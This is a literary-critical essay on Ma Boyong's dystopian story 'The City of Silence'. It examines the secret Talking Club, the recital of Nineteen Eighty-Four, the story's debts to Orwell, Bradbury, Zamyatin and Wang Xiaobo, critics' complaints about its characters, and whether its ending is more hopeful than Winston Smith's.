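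## What is the Talking Club for, and how does the ending compare with Winston Smith's?

The man who shouts at the bus stop complains, among other things, that his wife calls him only by his web access code. Police officers beat him and tape his mouth shut, but he looks blissful. When Arvardan describes this at his first meeting of the Talking Club, Lancelot isn't surprised, because one of his own colleagues broke down in the same way. Lancelot thinks people need a place to vent before they break down, and he values the club because it gives them one.

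### How to find the club

The members can't advertise, and approaching strangers would be too dangerous, so Lancelot, an engineer at the Capital's electricity company, designed a trail of puzzles. Artemis and Wagner use their jobs with the web authorities to plant it in official documents.

Arvardan's trail begins at the office where he collects his permit. The counter is too high for him to see the clerk, but he can tell that her voice is human. He is used to the computer-generated voice on his telephone, which he wishes "belonged to a real woman, smooth and mellow" (quoted in McMahon). On the bus home he strokes the papers that the clerk handled and feels a mark made with a fingernail. Five of the documents have one. He copies the marks onto the misted window in the order the clerk listed the documents, and they spell a word that directs him to the titles of five e-mails.

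He puts the e-mails in the same order and reads the first word of each title, which lead him to a dull forum about user training. He notices that the moderator's username begins with "Micheal" instead of "Michael", and that several other users have misspelled names too. He takes the first word from the title of each of their posts, sorts the words by the numbers in the usernames, and gets a day of the week and an address.

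The trail is also an entrance test. Wagner reasons that anyone who applies to use the discussion boards must miss the past and want excitement, and Lancelot wants members who are clever as well as eager for freedom. Only Arvardan and Duras have ever solved the puzzles. Duras, a newspaper editor, says modestly that playing with words is her job. The test admits too few people to build a movement, but the club has to stay small enough to fit into a bedroom.

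### What the members do there

The bedroom has fresh flowers, an Impressionist painting and a silver candlestick, but no computer. The members use names they chose themselves instead of their access codes. Artemis took hers from the Greek goddess and Lancelot his from King Arthur's knight, while Wagner and Duras evidently named themselves after the composer Richard Wagner and the French novelist Marguerite Duras. They sing, tell jokes and eat biscuits. When Artemis asks Arvardan what he would most like to do, he shouts the obscenity he heard at the bus stop. Wagner proposes making it the club's oath. From then on the three men shout it at every meeting, though they know it can't hurt the authorities.

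After the talk, the members pair off for sex, which they call by a diplomatic-sounding euphemism. The State allows only married couples to have sex, and it calculates how often and for how long from data such as the couple's income and the weather. Artemis explains that club members are free to choose their partners, just as they are free to choose their words. Nobody has to take part, and Lancelot leaves early that day to fetch his children.

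McMahon writes that the club "drastically improved" Arvardan's "outlook on life", and even his dizziness and the tightness in his chest go away. But he soon wants more, and tells Artemis that he envies Winston and Julia for having a room to themselves. She answers that the two of them must fit all their feelings into the weekly meetings, and that everywhere else they are their access codes.

One week Arvardan asks whether anyone else in the State meets in secret. Wagner has heard of radicals deep in the mountains who organise resistance and curse the firing squad before it shoots them. Arvardan asks whether the club could join them. Wagner replies, rather coldly, that the radicals live in places that offer nothing but free speech, not even clean water. Arvardan loves talking, but he isn't willing to give up the little he has for it, so he drops the subject.

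As a young man, Lancelot went to the mountains to join the radicals, but he lost his enthusiasm as the hardship wore on and came back. He now calls himself a deserter who hides in a girl's bedroom, drinks coffee and says he is satisfied. He gives Arvardan a slip of paper with an address he has not offered to the others, and tells him to memorise the address and swallow the paper.

Lancelot's bitterness seems justified. The members risk arrest for a few hours of pleasure that do the State no harm, and the relief may even help them obey for the rest of the week. Arvardan pictures the club as a last quiet moment behind drawn curtains on a train speeding towards a cliff. But the meetings also make him more aware of how little freedom he has elsewhere. He starts to notice hidden codes all over the web and realises there must be other illegal gatherings.

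In *A Topology of Hope*, Song (2021) discusses heterotopia, the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for a space of otherness within a society. In Song's view, such a space need not express either hope or despair. "Heterotopia" describes Artemis's bedroom much better than "resistance" does.

### A novel in one woman's memory

No printed copy of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* survives in the State, and the electronic library doesn't have it. Wagner says the authorities prefer electronic books because they can find an unhealthy word and replace it throughout the text, whereas correcting printed books would take too long. Possessing a real book is a serious crime, so Duras doesn't dare write the novel down. She stands in the middle of the room and tells it from memory, often reciting whole paragraphs word for word.

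The members use the novel to judge their own world. Artemis calls it the basis of the club, and Wagner grades Orwell's predictions. When Duras reaches the scene in which Julia slips Winston a note saying "I love you", Artemis is enthralled. Later, in bed, she remarks sadly that the word "love" is not on the current List. Arvardan says it to her at once. She thanks him so lightly that he is disappointed, but at the door she kisses him and whispers that she loves him too.

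| | *Nineteen Eighty-Four* | "The City of Silence" |
|---|---|---|
| "I love you" | Julia pretends to fall and slips Winston a note. | Duras tells the scene, and Arvardan and Artemis then say the words to each other. |
| The private room | Winston and Julia rent a room with a hidden telescreen. | Five people share Artemis's flat, where the curtains cannot stop the Active Listener. |
| The forbidden book | O'Brien supplies a treatise that he later claims to have helped write. | Duras recites *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. |
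| The rebels | O'Brien pretends to enrol the lovers in the Brotherhood, which may not exist. | Lancelot has lived with the radicals and passes on an address. |
| The late meeting | On a bitter March day, Winston and Julia admit that they betrayed each other. | On a cold spring day, Arvardan and Artemis meet and say nothing. |

Black Gate's reviewer thinks Ma didn't need to bring in Orwell's novel to make his point, but grants that the novel's reputation strengthens the warning. Any reader would understand a shrinking list of words without hearing about Winston. Without the novel, though, Arvardan would have no couple to envy and no unfinished story to wonder about, and the ban on the number 1984 would merely seem odd. The homage does invite comparison with a longer and much richer book, and Hu found Ma's story pale beside it. The science fiction writer Xia Jia is kinder in an essay at the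 end of Liu's anthology, where she describes the story as a tribute to Orwell that also portrays the invisible walls left standing after the Cold War.

### Is Orwell the only model?

Duras's recital also recalls the end of Bradbury's *Fahrenheit 451* (1953), in which fugitives memorise books so they can write them down again in better times. As a precaution, the hero, Montag, who knows part of Ecclesiastes, is to take over if anything happens to the man who has memorised it. Nobody in the Talking Club learns the novel from Duras, so when Arvardan loses her, he loses the book too.

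SFE mentions Bradbury and Zamyatin because of the hero's search for company, and Ma's empty streets and automated monitors also recall Bradbury. The closest match is probably Bradbury's short story "The Pedestrian" (1951), in which an empty police car arrests the only man still out walking on a November evening. Its opening sentence describes "that silence that was the city", which closely resembles Ma's title. Arvardan's first outing is also in November. These similarities don't prove that Ma had read the story.

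In Zamyatin's *We*, written around 1920, people have numbers instead of names and live in glass flats. They may lower the blinds only for sex, which requires a pink coupon. Rebels live outside the wall. Orwell reviewed *We* in 1946 and clearly learned from it, so Ma could have picked up some of this through Orwell. But the codes for names and the rationing of sex in Ma's story are closer to Zamyatin than to Orwell.

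The most revealing borrowing is Arvardan's name in the club, Wang Er. He says he once had a Chinese friend whose stories always had a hero with that name. The remark is strange in a State that claims no other country has ever existed, and may be left over from the New York setting. A note in the Hungarian edition of Liu's anthology identifies Wang Er as the hero of stories by Wang Xiaobo, a Chinese novelist and essayist who died in 1997. In Wang's best-known novella, *The Golden Age*, Wang Er has an affair with a doctor during the Cultural Revolution. He calls sex their "great friendship", and officials make the couple write repeated confessions about the affair. The Talking Club's euphemism looks like an allusion to that joke.

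Wang Xiaobo also wrote a famous essay, "The Silent Majority", about why he had long kept quiet. He read *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as a student in 1980 and later said that for him it was no longer a utopia but history. The name Wang Er therefore gives Chinese readers who recognise it a strong hint about where the story belongs, but most English readers will miss it.

The name Arvardan is so rare that it probably comes from Isaac Asimov's novel *Pebble in the Sky* (1950). Asimov's Bel Arvardan is an archaeologist who believes that humanity began on Earth, a theory that most scholars in the Galactic Empire reject. The two men share a stubborn interest in the past but have little else in common.

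Ma's story may also have an older Chinese influence. *I hope they really evolve into a different species from us*, a study of a story by Han Song, finds in it the critical realism of the early twentieth-century writer Lu Xun, and connects this mixture with what the scholar Cara Healey calls "generic hybridity". Ma's story allows a similar reading. In Lu Xun's "A Madman's Diary" (1918), only the madman sees that the people around him are cannibals. In Ma's story, the man at the bus stop calls the Capital a madhouse where the stronger patients bully the weaker and drive the sane mad. Lu Xun also wondered whether it was kind to wake people who were about to suffocate in their sleep in a windowless iron house. When Arvardan solves the club's puzzles, he feels as if somebody had cut breathing holes in a steel mask. These echoes are looser than the name Wang Er, and a Chinese author could produce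 them without meaning to.

### Are the characters too thin?

Hu's main complaint is that the characters are unrealistic. She considers the story "a particularly bad case" of this problem, which spoils the anthology for her, and she finds the female love interest "just as beautiful as she is emotionally unavailable".

The story explains part of this. Arvardan is dull because he has lived alone for years with a list of words. When it is his turn to name a hobby, he can't think of one, because he has never had to. Artemis keeps her distance because she knows what the authorities would do to the two of them.

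That defence isn't very convincing for the women. Ma repeatedly describes Artemis's white skin and dark eyes, and has her pour the drinks and wash up while Wagner and Lancelot explain how the State works. She does have one good idea of her own, that the authorities act out of fear of what people might say. Duras knows an entire novel by heart but rarely gives an opinion of it. Orwell had the same weakness. His Julia falls asleep while Winston reads the forbidden treatise aloud, and Winston tells her that she is "only a rebel from the waist downwards". Still, Julia starts the affair, plans the couple's meetings, and has a temper and a sense of humour. Hu is right that Artemis largely remains what she was when she first appeared as a pleasant voice behind a counter, a lonely man's daydream.

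### From the arrest to the last walk

In the last instalment that Arvardan hears, Winston tells Julia that they are the dead. She repeats it, and a third voice says the same to them. Duras stops there, and Artemis is delighted because they can look forward to the next part all week. But Arvardan falls ill after the heating failure and misses the next meeting, and he lies in bed wondering whose voice it was.

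The voice comes from the telescreen behind the picture. The Thought Police take the lovers to the Ministry of Love, where O'Brien tortures Winston until he can believe that two and two make five. Winston still has not betrayed Julia, but in Room 101 O'Brien threatens to let starving rats eat his face, and Winston screams at him to do it to Julia instead. Afterwards the Party lets him go. He sits in a café drinking gin and daydreaming about the bullet that will one day kill him, and he loves Big Brother.

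Arvardan escapes all of this. After ten days in bed he sets out for the club with two croissants, some ginger beer and a packet of sugar, the extra rations the authorities gave him for his illness. From the street he sees that Artemis's window is open and her curtains are drawn back. An Active Listener stands nearby. Arvardan turns round, takes the bus home and buries his face in his pillow, too frightened to cry aloud.

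Three weeks pass and nobody comes for Arvardan. He supposes that the others refused to give him away, or that they could only tell the police about a programmer called Wang Er. The second explanation can't be right, because Artemis knows his access code and has even recited it to him in bed. Perhaps the police know about him and don't care, or need his work. Otherwise Artemis kept quiet about him, and so did Wagner, who could presumably have looked him up. If so, Artemis did for Arvardan what Winston could not do for Julia, though Arvardan never thinks of it.

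By the time he sees her again, the List is empty, and he is on his way to return his now useless permit for the discussion boards. She stands in the lamplight in a black uniform, looking ten years older, her face lined and her blank eyes seeming to stare through him. The story doesn't show what happened to her, and her face is his only evidence. She comes closer and hesitantly opens her mouth. He remembers Lancelot's address and thinks that it may be time for a trip to the mountains, since he has nothing left to lose and somebody has to do it. Then he walks past her without a word and disappears among the other grey figures in the street.

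A hopeful reader can point out that Arvardan refused to join the radicals earlier because he still had something to lose, and preferred sleeping with Artemis to leaving for the mountains. By destroying the club, the authorities have taken away what kept him quiet, and if Lancelot was right about letting off steam, they have made the State a little less safe. The same reader can add that Arvardan never heard the rest of the novel, and that nobody has taught him that the State will rule for ever, as O'Brien spends months teaching Winston about the Party.

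Arvardan's actions are less encouraging. He keeps walking towards a government office, and Ma never shows him turning towards the mountains. The address may be out of date, and the police have probably questioned Lancelot, who gave it to him. Black Gate's reviewer calls the radicals "distant and ineffectual". Artemis has just tried to speak to Arvardan, and he didn't even touch her hand. Winston and Julia, broken as they are, at least tell each other the truth when they meet in the park.

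The bleak reading fits Arvardan's actions better, and there is no good reason to assume that he ever reaches the mountains. But he still remembers everything, including the address, and he can still want to go, while Winston can no longer want anything the Party doesn't. Later Chinese novels have come closer to Orwell in this respect. Song describes Chan Koonchung's *The Fat Years* (2009) as a Chinese "Nineteen Eighty-Four" scenario, in which the state makes the whole population forget its recent past. At the end of Ma Jian's *China Dream*, the hero's memories have vanished and his mind is clear. *China Dream by Ma Jian is a scathing satire*, a review in the South China Morning Post, likens this to Winston's fate.

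Some readers find hope in Orwell's novel too. In 2003 Margaret Atwood argued that the use of standard English and the past tense in the appendix on Newspeak shows that the Party fell. Thomas Pynchon made a similar suggestion in a foreword that year. A footnote in the first chapter supports their view by referring readers to the appendix, which makes it part of the book from the start (Orwell, 1949). Orwell also refused to let an American book club cut the appendix, though the refusal could have cost him a great deal of money.

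The past tense is weak evidence that the Party fell, because most novels use it. Ma's narrator uses it too, along with many words that nobody in the Capital may say by the end, and few readers would conclude from this that the State has fallen. The appendix is better evidence because it reads like the work of a later scholar, who treats the switch to Newspeak by 2050 as something people once expected. That makes Atwood's reading plausible, but Winston is finished either way. Ma's story has no such document, so its only sign of a future beyond the State is an address that Arvardan remembers.
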